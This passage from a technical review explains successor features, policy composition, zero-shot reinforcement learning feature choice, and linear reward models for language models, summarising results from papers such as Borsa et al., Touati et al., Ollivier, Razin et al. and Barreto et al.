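Storing a separate ψ for each policy becomes expensive as tasks accumulate. It also wastes information, because what the agent knows about one policy tells it nothing about the policy for slightly different weights. Di Ventura and colleagues regard this as the main limit on scaling the method up. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, dealt with it by training a single network ψ(s,a,z), where z is a weight vector that stands for a policy, namely the one that is optimal for z. The value of that policy under the current weights is then

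Q(s,a,w,z) = ψ(s,a,z)·w.

The weights z select the policy whose behaviour the network predicts, and the weights w score that prediction, so z and w can differ. For a new task w, the agent chooses a set of vectors z and applies generalised policy improvement across the corresponding policies. If the set contains only the weights of past training tasks, this is essentially the original method. If it contains only w, the agent relies entirely on the network's estimate of the feature totals for a policy it has never practised.

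Borsa and colleagues extended the transfer bound to cover any such set. In this bound, including w itself reduces the distance to the nearest policy to zero, but the network's predictions may be poor there. Past training weights are further away, but the predictions for them are usually better. Adding more vectors can also loosen the bound, because the error term depends on the worst prediction in the set.

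Interpolating between training tasks works when small changes in z produce small changes in ψ, but they don't always. At a damage weight of −0.95, the robot's best plan switches from fast-fast to fast-careful. Both plans have the same value at that weight, but the feature totals jump from (10, 2, 4) to (8, 0, 3.5), and a smooth network would blur the jump. The improvement step offers some protection, because the agent can still compare policies from the training weights on either side. Borsa and colleagues tested their network in a large three-dimensional environment, where the agent navigated from first-person images, and the network transferred to tasks outside its training set.

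### Choosing which policies to store

Neither theorem determines which tasks the agent should practise. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, found an answer in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several separate goals, such as speed and safety. If each feature is treated as a goal, learning successor features for every w is the same problem as finding good policies for every trade-off between the goals. The solution is known in that field as a convex coverage set. It contains, for every choice of weights, the feature totals of at least one policy that is optimal for those weights.

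If an agent has stored policies that cover the weights in this way, generalised policy improvement gives an optimal policy for every w, because the best policy for w is among the stored ones and the combined policy is at least as good as any of those.

Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds such a set one policy at a time. The parcel robot shows how, if we fix the parcel weight at 1 and the energy weight at −0.2 and let the damage weight d vary between 0 and −3:

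1. Find the best plan at each end of the range. At d = 0 it is fast-fast, and at d = −3 it is fast-careful.
2. Find where the best stored plan changes. Fast-fast scores 9.2 + 2d and fast-careful always scores 7.3, so the lines cross at d = −0.95. Alegre and colleagues call such a point a corner weight.
3. Find the best plan at the corner. If it beats the stored plans, add it and look for new corners. Here no plan scores more than 7.3, so the search is over.

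By a 1988 theorem, the stored policies fall furthest short of the optimum at one of the corners, so SFOLS needs to check only those. With many features there can be many corners, so it first tries the one with the largest possible improvement, which it estimates with a linear program. It stops after a finite number of rounds.

Two plans are therefore enough for every damage weight in this range. Careful-careful becomes the best plan only if a unit of energy outweighs four parcels, and careful-fast only if damage counts as good. Alegre and colleagues consider weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 doesn't change which plan is best, but because weights can't be negative, a feature that might count either for or against a plan has to appear twice, once with its sign reversed.

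The agent often doesn't need the whole set. In a standard test where a submarine trades a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it, generalised policy improvement could reproduce the best behaviour for every trade-off once SFOLS had learned three policies. On a robot arm with four targets, SFOLS solved the problem after five rounds, and the competing methods still hadn't quite matched it after fifteen more. One competing method, which always trained next on the weights where the stored policies scored worst, led for the first five rounds in a version of the four-room world and then stopped improving. A low score is a poor guide to what to train on next, because even the best policy scores badly on some tasks.

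*Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) uses policies that each control one feature. Each of k features is divided into m ranges, and one policy is trained to bring the feature into each range, for a total of km policies. Combining these policies can reach at least (m+1)^k goals, where the extra 1 covers the option of ignoring a feature's value. With six features and nine ranges, 54 policies can reach a million goals. To pursue a goal, the agent puts a weight of 1 on each desired range, and the improvement rule then leads it to whichever unmet condition it can satisfy soonest.

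The guarantee holds only if each policy leaves the other features as they were and the order of the steps does not matter, so the method suits tidying a room but not cooking a meal. Even then, the agent is guaranteed only to reach the goal, not to reach it efficiently. In the test world, an agent dragged two shapes around a room, and the first condition did not strictly hold because moving a shape also moved the agent. Even so, agents that had practised the 54 policies without any reward solved new tasks most of the time within about 50,000 steps, while deep Q-learning from scratch typically needed more than 400,000.

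### When the environment changes

All of these results assume that only the weights change. Suppose someone moves the fragile goods from room 2 to room 1 overnight. The owner's weights stay the same, and the robot still has them exactly right, but its stored ψ still predicts no damage from fast work in room 1 and 2 units of damage in room 2. So it hurries through room 1, takes care in room 2, and scores 1.3 where it expected 7.3. Because the error is in ψ and not in the weights, the robot has to learn ψ again for every stored policy that passes through these rooms.

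*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies a second assumption besides fixed dynamics, that there is only one decision-maker. If two robots share a building, a change in one robot's policy changes what follows from the other's actions, so the other's stored totals go out of date even though the building is the same. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies environments that never stop changing, where an agent has to keep revising both its features and ψ. Learning about the present can then interfere with what the agent learned before.

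In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) extend the method to changed dynamics. They assume that the probability of each transition is a weighted sum of fixed transition features, with weights p. For example, p could describe how slippery a floor is. The agent learns a matrix τ in place of the vector ψ and computes an action's value as pᵀτw, so it can use new dynamics weights p and new reward weights w at the same time.

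Their bound measures the difference between the new dynamics and those of stored task j by a mismatch term

κⱼ = min(2, L‖p − pⱼ‖),

where L depends on the transition features. It is an upper limit on the summed difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities, which can never exceed 2. The loss is then at most

2/(1−γ) · [φmax minⱼ(‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1−γ)) + γφmax‖w‖/(1−γ)² · maxⱼ κⱼ + ‖w‖ρ],

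where ρ is the error in the learned τ. If the dynamics are the same everywhere, every κⱼ is zero and only the familiar terms remain. The term with the largest κⱼ is there because pᵀτw applies the new dynamics only to the first step and the stored dynamics to everything after it. One stored task with very different dynamics can therefore mislead the agent, even if another fits perfectly, because any of them may supply the highest value.

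This guarantee weakens very quickly as the mismatch grows. At γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the largest mismatch by 1,800φmax‖w‖, but two policies can never differ in value by more than 20φmax‖w‖, so a mismatch of little more than 0.01 makes the bound uninformative. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from its experiments.

Nikulski and colleagues used a three-by-four grid with one blocked cell, one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Every step carried a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slipped sideways. They trained the agent on four combinations of step penalty and slipperiness and tested it on 620, giving it the true weights each time. The baseline was a network of the kind Borsa and colleagues introduced, trained on the same four combinations. Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent picks the optimal action.

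| Method | Training varied | Policy accuracy | Mean error in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | rewards and dynamics | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Universal successor features | rewards and dynamics | 86.7% | 0.131 |
| Robust version, dynamics only | dynamics | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| Robust version, rewards only | rewards | 86.8% | 0.186 |

The baseline had no input for the dynamics, so it learned one compromise for all its training environments, and its errors were smallest when the floor was about as slippery as their average. The version that trained on varied dynamics but a single step cost had the least accurate values but the second-best policy, because values can be very wrong and still rank the actions correctly. The gap of about seven percentage points between the full method and the baseline amounts to less than one cell on average, because the world is so small. Nikulski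 and colleagues supplied the features for both rewards and transitions, and left learning them to later work.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions in people

If people store predictions like ψ, they should adapt more easily to new rewards than to new transitions. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task, in which participants first learned two sequences of three pictures, A–B–C and X–Y–Z, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again, but only from B and Y onward, and with one change. In one condition, the two rewards were swapped. In the other, B now led to Z and Y to C, while the rewards at C and Z stayed the same. Finally, participants chose between A and X, which they had not seen since the change. Either change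 should reverse their preference.

A learner that stores only the values of A and X fails in both conditions because it has had no chance to update them. A learner that plans with a world model succeeds in both. A learner with stored successors succeeds only when the rewards change, because it still predicts that A leads to C and has learned C's new value. When the transitions change, its prediction is wrong and stays wrong until the learner starts from A again.

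In two experiments, people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. A learner that relied only on stored successor predictions would not adapt to changed transitions at all, so people's weaker adaptation to them is consistent with a mixture of stored predictions and planning. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that the same research found people also have trouble when a change calls for a different choice later on. Successor features have the same difficulty, because ψ at the start of a path predicts what will happen if the agent keeps making its old choices. Generalised policy improvement avoids this problem when a stored policy already makes the new choice.

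## Which features should be learned, and which values do they cover?

The features described so far came from people who knew the tasks or from the rewards of earlier tasks. Zero-shot reinforcement learning uses neither. The agent first explores its environment, or studies a record of past exploration, without any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy at once, with no more learning or planning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) defined the problem in these terms. Some researchers call such agents behavioural foundation models, and *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) traces the name to the variety of behaviour that one model can generate.

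When the first phase ends, the agent lacks only the weights. It has features φ and, usually, a network like the one Borsa and colleagues introduced, which predicts ψ for the best policy under any weights.

### From sampled rewards to weights

As in Barreto and colleagues' method, the agent can estimate them by linear regression, here on a sample of states with their rewards (10,000 of them in most of Touati and colleagues' tests). The best-fitting weights are

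w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr].

The second factor measures how strongly each feature correlates with the reward, and the first corrects for overlap between features. If the reward lies in the span of the features, their product gives the right weights. Otherwise, the reward equals w·φ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with every feature in the sample, and the agent acts on w·φ and ignores the remainder. Touati and Ollivier (2021), who call the features B, write in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0".

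Suppose the parcel robot has learned features for parcels and energy but none for damage. Its owner's rewards are still 2.7 for careful work in either room, 4.6 for fast work in room 1 and −1.4 for fast work in room 2. Fast work has the same parcel and energy features in both rooms, so regression can only give it an average reward. If the sample contains both kinds of fast work equally often, the average is 1.6, and the robot works carefully everywhere and scores 5.4, when it could have scored 7.3. If three quarters of the fast work in the sample took place in room 1, the average is 3.1, and the robot works fast everywhere and scores 3.2. The owner's values are the same in both cases, but they lie outside the span of the learned features, so the values the robot learns depend on the choice of sample.

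The weights also become hard to interpret. In the first case they are −2 for parcels and 5.8 for energy, as if the owner disliked moving parcels. The part of the owner's values that the weighted sum leaves out is 3 for fast work in room 1 and −3 for fast work in room 2. An owner who cared only about this part would get weights of zero, and the robot would rank all four plans equally.

### Why some features reach further than others

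With one indicator per state, the span contains every reward on states, but the number of features grows with the environment. Touati and colleagues give an example where two features do the work of n. An agent moves left or right around a circle of n places, and its features are cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n). If the reward is 1 at some place g and 0 elsewhere, regression gives

w·φ(s) = (2/n) cos(2π(s − g)/n).

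This is a smooth hill with its top at g. It describes the reward very poorly, accounting for only 2% of the squared reward when there are 100 places. But an agent that climbs the hill takes the shortest route to g, so its policy is optimal.

The same features fail for someone who likes two opposite places equally. The two preferences cancel, so the weights are zero. Adding the cosine and sine of twice the angle would fix this, because they have the same values at opposite places.

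A complete description of the state can do worse than these two features. In an open maze, the coordinates x and y fully specify the agent's position. But every weighted sum of them is a tilted plane, which is highest at an edge, so no weights can describe a goal in the middle. Touati and colleagues believe this is why several feature-learning methods failed in their maze. Those methods learn to encode the state, which was already a pair of coordinates.

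### Three ways of learning features

Laplacian features extend the circle example to other environments. Training minimises E‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², the average squared difference between the features of successive states, while a second term keeps the features distinct from one another. The learned features vary slowly along the paths in the data. They are eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the transitions between states, which means that applying the matrix to them only rescales them.

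The forward-backward method of Touati and Ollivier learns features and successor features together. It starts from the successor representation, the expected discounted visits M(s,a,s′) to each state s′, and approximates it as a product:

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,w)·B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. An action's value is the sum of M(s,a,s′) r(s′) over all s′, which now equals F(s,a,w)·E[B r]. So the agent sets w = E[B r] and picks the action with the highest F(s,a,w)·w. F depends on w because each w has its own policy.

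If the product matched M exactly, the policy would be optimal for every reward. In continuous environments, an exact match requires infinitely many features. Touati and colleagues note that with d features, the policy is guaranteed to be exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, as with successor features. F then contains the successor features of B, after a change of scale.

Using too few features blurs the reward. For example, in a small maze with 25 features, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. A designer who knows which variables the reward will depend on can train B on those alone. In a version of Ms. Pac-Man, B received only the player's position, which covers every reward that depends only on position, linearly or not, and no others.

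Latent prediction trains a network to predict its own features of later states. Prediction becomes trivial if the network gives every state the same features, so these methods need a safeguard, such as predicting the output of an older, slowly changing copy of the network. *TD-JEPA* (2025) extends the prediction from the next step to the long run. One encoder supplies the features φ, another describes the current state, and a predictor uses that description, an action and the weights to estimate the discounted total of φ. The predictor's output therefore approximates ψ. Latent prediction had often served as an extra training signal for other methods, but in *TD-JEPA* the agent gets its policies directly from the predictor.

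### The 2023 comparison

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward features with ten other kinds on 13 tasks, which involved reaching goals in a maze or making simulated robots stand, walk, run, jump or flip. Each method learned from datasets that exploring agents had collected without rewards for these tasks. As a baseline, they trained TD3, a standard algorithm, separately for each task on the same data with that task's rewards.

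Forward-backward agents averaged 81% of TD3's score, and 85% on their best dataset. Laplacian features came second with 74%. The rest did well on some robots and badly on others, although even random features worked on the four-legged robot. All the environments were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues warn that results may differ in environments with randomness. They also note that nobody had yet shown precisely how the choice of features affects performance on later tasks.

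### The best features for random rewards

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, worked this out for three families of tasks:

- Every state-action pair has an independent random reward, drawn from a Gaussian distribution.
- A single random goal has a reward.
- Several random places have rewards of random size and sign.

The derivation assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy π₀, typically the exploration policy that collected the data. A penalty enforces this, with strength T. When T is large, the agent can only shift its choices slightly towards actions with a positive advantage, meaning actions with a higher value than the average under π₀. Its gain over π₀ is then about

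(‖A‖² − ‖A − Â‖²) / (2T(1−γ)),

where A holds the true advantages, Â the advantages computed from the fitted weights, and ‖·‖² is an average of squares over the data. The error in this formula is of order 1/T².

Good features therefore preserve the part of the reward that creates large differences between actions. The best d features turn out to be the d independent reward patterns with the largest advantages for their size, and they are the same for all three families. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, they are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues of

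Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\*, where Δ = I − γP

and P contains the transition probabilities under π₀. The matrix Δ⁻¹ is the successor representation of π₀, and the star stands for the same thing with time reversed. These features capture differences between distant parts of the environment. With γ close to 0 the answer is the opposite, because an agent that only compares immediate rewards needs fine local detail.

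Laplacian features come from Δ + Δ\*, which generally has different eigenfunctions. The two sets agree if every transition can run backwards with matching probability, but a moving robot usually can't reverse its velocity in one action. Forward-backward features come from an approximation to Δ⁻¹. Both types of features are closer to the optimum than those from the other methods tested in 2023, and Ollivier suggests this may explain why they did best.

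Ollivier proved that we can't tell good features from bad ones by the size of the error they leave in the Bellman equation. With N state-action pairs and a random reward from the first or second family, the expected squared error is N − d for any d independent features. If ψ is exact, this error is the part of the reward that regression drops. So on average, every set of d independent features keeps the same amount of a random reward, and the sets differ only in which part they keep.

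It is uncertain how well the theory's results hold when the agent moves far from π₀, and Ollivier gave no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

### Results from 2026

Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a learning method on a similar idea in *SUAF*. Their features measure how much the current action changes where the agent will be later, compared with the average action under the reference policy. The agent computes an action's effect on immediate reward exactly and uses the features only to estimate its effect on later rewards. Tang and colleagues proved that keeping the k strongest patterns minimizes the error in this estimate, both on average over random rewards and for the worst reward of a given size.

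They compared the method with seven others on two simulated runners, a four-legged "ant" in a large maze, and a robot arm that moves a cube. BYOL-γ, like TD-JEPA, uses latent prediction. ICVF learns to predict outcomes under many goals, and HILP learns features in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. One-step forward-backward learns only about the policy that collected the data, then improves on it once. The table gives average returns for the runners and success rates for the ant and the robot arm.

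| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Ant maze | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 228 | 125 | 9% | 6% |
| BYOL-γ | 227 | 127 | 21% | 13% |
| TD-JEPA | 316 | 185 | 14% | 8% |
| ICVF | 619 | 187 | 23% | 13% |
| HILP | 393 | 116 | 34% | 30% |
| Forward-backward | 400 | 271 | 25% | 2% |
| One-step forward-backward | 379 | 378 | 30% | 3% |
| SUAF | 445 | 375 | 35% | 21% |

No method is best on every task. HILP is best with the cube and worst on the cheetah, while Laplacian features, which came second in 2023, are among the three lowest in every column. SUAF is first or second in every column, though its differences from the leaders on the cheetah and in the ant maze are too small to be meaningful. The best success rates are only about a third.

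Tang and colleagues computed the optimal policy in three small worlds so they could measure how much of the gap between the data-collecting policy and the optimum each method closed. In a grid world, TD-JEPA closed 99% of the gap on one set of tasks and SUAF closed 77%, but on rewards held back for testing, TD-JEPA closed 45% and SUAF 87%. The ranking also reversed in a world with four rooms. In the third world, where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, SUAF was ahead on both sets but closed only 26% and 30% of the gap. A good score on one set of rewards is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, even in a world with a few hundred states.

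### What regression assumes about the reward

Ollivier (2025) showed in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that using regression means assuming something about which rewards are likely. Many rewards lead to the same w. An agent that is told only w can't distinguish them, so on average it does best by following the optimal policy for their mean. If rewards are white noise (the reward in each state is an independent Gaussian random number), this mean is exactly w·φ. The part of the reward that regression drops is then as likely to be good as bad in any state, so the agent is right to ignore it.

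Maximising w·φ may be wrong for other kinds of reward. For example, if the agent in the maze with coordinates as features knows that every task is to reach a single goal, then the fitted w identifies the goal exactly, and the agent should go there. An agent that maximises w·φ goes to the edge of the maze instead.

Features trained for the best average performance on white-noise rewards can also be very narrow. Ollivier analysed an agent that can reach any state and stay there, with γ close to 1 and only one feature. The best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. The agent checks the reward in those two states, goes to the better one and ignores the rest of the environment. Smoother Gaussian rewards have the same effect. Ollivier takes this as a sign that such rewards poorly match the tasks people care about. He suggests mixing them with goals and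 other sparse rewards, though nobody knows how much this helps.

### From random rewards to people's values

Unlike white noise, people's values are correlated across situations. Someone who minds damage in one room will usually mind it in the next. The part of those values that the features miss also need not average out to zero. A random reward is as likely to favour breakages as to penalise them, but an owner's reward nearly always penalises them, so a robot without a damage feature leaves out that penalty.

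The choice of features also doesn't depend on how much something matters to people. With γ close to 1, the features at the top of Ollivier's ranking describe broad differences, such as which wing of a building the robot is in. Features that describe brief local events, such as startling a child in a corridor, rank much lower, however strongly the owner feels about such events. The theory also assumes that the reference policy keeps returning to every state, which excludes permanent damage unless somebody resets the environment. So none of these criteria guarantees that the span includes what people care about, even when the world model represents everything relevant. Later sections cover how much harm this does and whether human values have the form of a weighted sum at all.

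The size of the regression error does not reliably predict whether an agent will choose well. In the circle of 100 places, regression left 98% of the squared reward unexplained, yet the agent still behaved optimally. For the parcel robot without a damage feature, regression left only about half unexplained, but the robot chose the wrong plan.

Adding features lets their weighted sums express more values, but it makes the policies harder to learn. Agents usually practise on random weight vectors. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) showed that as the number of features grows, most of these vectors define rewards that the agent cannot affect. All policies then score nearly the same, so the agent has little to learn from. Standard methods did much worse beyond 100 features, and on two of three simulated robots they almost failed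 with 750 and 1,000 features.

To fix this, Bendib and colleagues take the weights from the data. They compute the discounted feature totals for a recorded stretch of behaviour, scale them to length 1, and use them as weights, so that the agent practises tasks related to what some agent has actually done. This raised scores by 20% on average and kept them fairly stable up to 1,000 features. But the agent gets little practice at possible behaviour that is rarely recorded, and they acknowledge that the method still can't handle rewards outside the span of the features.

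Gaps in the data also cause errors for values within the features' span. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward agents overestimate actions missing from their data, and that the problem grows as datasets get smaller or less varied. When he removed every leftward move from a maze dataset, the agent could reach neither of two goals. A version trained to give low values to missing actions reached both, so the remaining moves were enough.

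Rewards that come from a person's reactions often can't be sampled in advance, because the person has to see the behaviour first. Bagot and colleagues therefore let the agent learn its weights while it acts. It keeps a running regression estimate and favours policies that either score well under that estimate or visit combinations of features it has rarely seen. In a small grid world, this produced sensible exploration. They count it as an advantage that an agent with features for position but not speed doesn't waste time trying different speeds.

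If the person does care about speed, however, the agent has no reason to find out, because its measure of uncertainty depends on which features it has visited and not on how well the weights fit the rewards. A parcel robot without a damage feature would treat fast work in room 2 as familiar after seeing it in room 1. It would attribute the owner's contradictory reactions, 4.6 and −1.4, to noise and grow more certain of its weights with every trip.

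## Do the reward models of language models work this way?

Developers of language models also turn human judgements into weighted sums. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To make its answers more useful or less harmful, developers often train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as people would. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly.

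### From a hidden state to a score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the usual design. A reward model starts as a copy of an existing language model. For a prompt x and a response y, the network computes a hidden state h(x,y), a vector that often has several thousand numbers. A language model's last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear head, a single weight vector u that gives the score:

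r(x,y) = u·h(x,y).

To collect training data, they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts scores into the probability of each choice:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)))).

A lead of 1 point means people choose y 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model gives the same formula when someone has only two options. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so the data can't be used to tell whether a good answer to one question should get a higher score than a good answer to another.

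### Features that change along with the weights

Much of the earlier algebra carries over. The score covers a whole response, so a language model's value is the average score of its responses, and u moves outside the average just as w did:

value of π = u·E[h(x,y)].

The average hidden state is the counterpart of the feature expectations μ(π).

The analogy fails in training. Abbeel and Ng fixed their features first and then looked for weights, but developers usually train the whole reward model, so the hidden state h changes along with the head's weights u. The reward model can therefore express rewards outside the span of the original hidden states. The earlier layers could even compute the entire reward and pass it to the head as one number, which is the trivial case of using the reward as its own feature.

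The individual weights also mean little. If we double one number in the hidden state and halve its weight, every score stays the same. Nobody has defined what the numbers in the hidden state measure, either.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose weights people can interpret. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given text, in the hope that each feature stands for a single concept. Their list had 16 times as many features as the hidden state had numbers, with at most 0.3% active at once. The linear head took these features as its input. GPT-4o then described the features from the texts that activated them. One responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical matters such as privacy. When Zhang and colleagues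 changed the weights on some safety-related features, the scores shifted as intended on the target data and barely changed on the original data.

Even these features aren't quite fixed, because Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but trained the layers that feed it. Its inputs are no longer the ones it learned to separate. Readable weights can also raise new questions. *SparseRM* (2025), which uses a similar design, reports that four of its ten most prominent features for truthfulness directly concern whether a statement is correct, so anyone inspecting the weights could ask why the other six count.

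### Scores from a linear head and scores from token probabilities

A language model can also score responses without a head. Razin and colleagues call a reward model with a linear head explicit, and compare it with an implicit one, whose score is

r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable. Both kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, so they differ only in how they compute the score.

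In one test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four hand-written responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models scored the agreeing response higher only about 2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either general chat or mathematics data. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly.

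| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same data set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

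To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues analysed a single training step, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. Suppose people chose a response with hidden state h⁺ over one with hidden state h⁻. An explicit model's score for any other response, with hidden state h, then changes in proportion to

h·(h⁺ − h⁻).

A paraphrase of the chosen response has a similar hidden state, so its score rises too. In an implicit model, the change in score also depends on which tokens the responses share. The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, so making one word more probable can make its synonym less probable, and the paraphrase's score may fall.

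Razin and colleagues found that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Others had suggested that implicit models do worse because they have to learn both. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. The implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model, but could not write a single correct route.

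The linear head does well with new wording because hidden states already reflect meaning before anyone collects human judgements of the responses. But the explicit models trained on chat still lost almost nine percentage points when the wording changed, and they did worse than the implicit models on mathematics and code, a result that Razin and colleagues leave for later work to explain. The assumption of fixed hidden states was false in these experiments, which trained the whole network, but the predicted pattern still appeared.

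### What theory with fixed features leaves out

Theoretical work on using reward models to improve a policy typically assumes linear rewards over fixed, known features. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that this skips the problem of finding the features. They analyse a simple case where a network has to find one. Each input x is a vector of d random numbers, and the true reward is

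r\*(x) = σ\*(θ\*·x),

where θ\* is a hidden direction and σ\* is an unknown curve. Statisticians call this a single-index model. Only the position along θ\* affects the reward, but the reward may rise and fall along that line.

Training has two stages. In the first, the neurons of the network's first layer turn towards θ\*. In the second, the researchers freeze this layer and fit the readout weights by regression. Their bound on the number of samples for the first stage grows roughly in proportion to d for some curves, and as a higher power of d for others. Fixed-feature theory leaves out these samples because it takes the features as given and starts at the second stage.

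Good features and a good fit still don't guarantee a good policy. Developers commonly maximise the learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the original policy π_ref. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where a lower temperature β favours high scores more strongly. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 responses from the original policy deserve a score of 0 and get it, while the last one deserves −1 but gets +1. The reward model is almost perfect on the original responses. At β = 1, the bad response becomes only slightly more common, going from 0.1% to 0.27% of the total. At β = 0.1, it makes up 96%.

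Higuchi and colleagues therefore judge a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces. In their bounds, lowering the temperature magnifies the readout's errors, and weighting the regression samples with an imperfect earlier reward model magnifies them further. The first stage needs a temperature above a fixed threshold, because otherwise the network can fit a few misleading high-scoring samples before it finds the right direction. Developers can lower the temperature after that stage.

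Higuchi and colleagues' setup differs greatly from a real reward model. Real inputs are text rather than Gaussian vectors, people's judgements depend on more than one direction, and raters choose between responses instead of giving the noisy scores that the analysis assumes. The analysis also doesn't cover how a reward model can become less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those that people judged, which a later section discusses.

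### Shared features with personal weights

Some reward models separate features from weights so that they can serve people who disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question where 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. If a chatbot always gives the more popular answer, 49% of users are always unhappy. If it gives each answer in proportion to its popularity, each user is unhappy about half the time.

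André Barreto also led the 2016 work on successor features, and this reward model has the same form. The reward for person i is

rᵢ(x,y) = wᵢ·φ(x,y).

Each choice in the training data needs an anonymous label for the rater who made it. The network learns φ from all the raters together, along with a weight vector for each rater. The developers then freeze φ and only have to find w for a new user. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a logistic regression on the differences φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution.

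Barreto and colleagues tested the design with simulated raters and about 61,000 training examples from UltraFeedback, the chat data that Razin and colleagues also used. They wrote 13 features that a program can compute, such as a response's length and its number of adverbs. Each rater either liked or disliked each feature, so there were 8,192 possible raters. The reward model, built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, had to learn its own features from the raters' choices.

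With 32 learned features and ten choices from each of 500 new users, the method correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. An ordinary reward model did worse, and refitting its last layer to each user's ten choices did not help. Networks with a more complex user-specific part also did poorly, probably because ten choices are too few for so many parameters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, received the ten choices in their prompts and did no better than chance. On new examples from raters who had taken part in training, the method and variational preference learning, which encodes a user's past choices as a hidden vector, were both right about 61.5% of the time.

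Barreto and colleagues take the refitted layer's failure as a sign that features learned from pooled choices can't capture how people differ. A plausible explanation is that opposing preferences cancel out when choices are pooled. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length doesn't help predict a pooled choice, so training does little to make the network compute it.

The number of raters also matters. According to their error bound, even if each rater made unlimited choices, some error would remain that only more raters could reduce. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when a different rater makes each choice, though developers may not always be able to recruit that many raters.

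The fitted weights can also guide a language model's output. Barreto and colleagues scored up to 40 ready-made responses to each prompt and selected the highest-scoring one for each simulated user. Users preferred this response to the one chosen using the ordinary reward model more often than the reverse, and the advantage grew with the number of responses scored. Methods based on successor features could, in principle, use the same weights to produce a personal policy directly, but the experiment didn't test this.

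Because the simulated raters were built as weighted sums, these results can't show whether real people's preferences have that form. A further test used existing reward models trained on human choices as stand-ins for users. In most cases, the method matched or beat both the ordinary reward model and the version with a refitted layer. But each stand-in reflects the average of many people, and the researchers had removed the examples on which nearly all the stand-ins agreed.

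Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed almost the same design at about the same time and tested it on real people. They start with the hidden state e(x,y) of an existing reward model, which has 4,096 numbers and stays frozen. A learned matrix A converts it into a few basis rewards, and each person has weights on these:

rᵢ(x,y) = wᵢ·(A e(x,y)).

Each person has a linear head with 4,096 weights, but that head is a mixture of a few shared heads, so a handful of the person's choices can be enough to find it. The mixing weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the mixture can represent someone who dislikes what one basis reward favours only if another basis reward favours the opposite.

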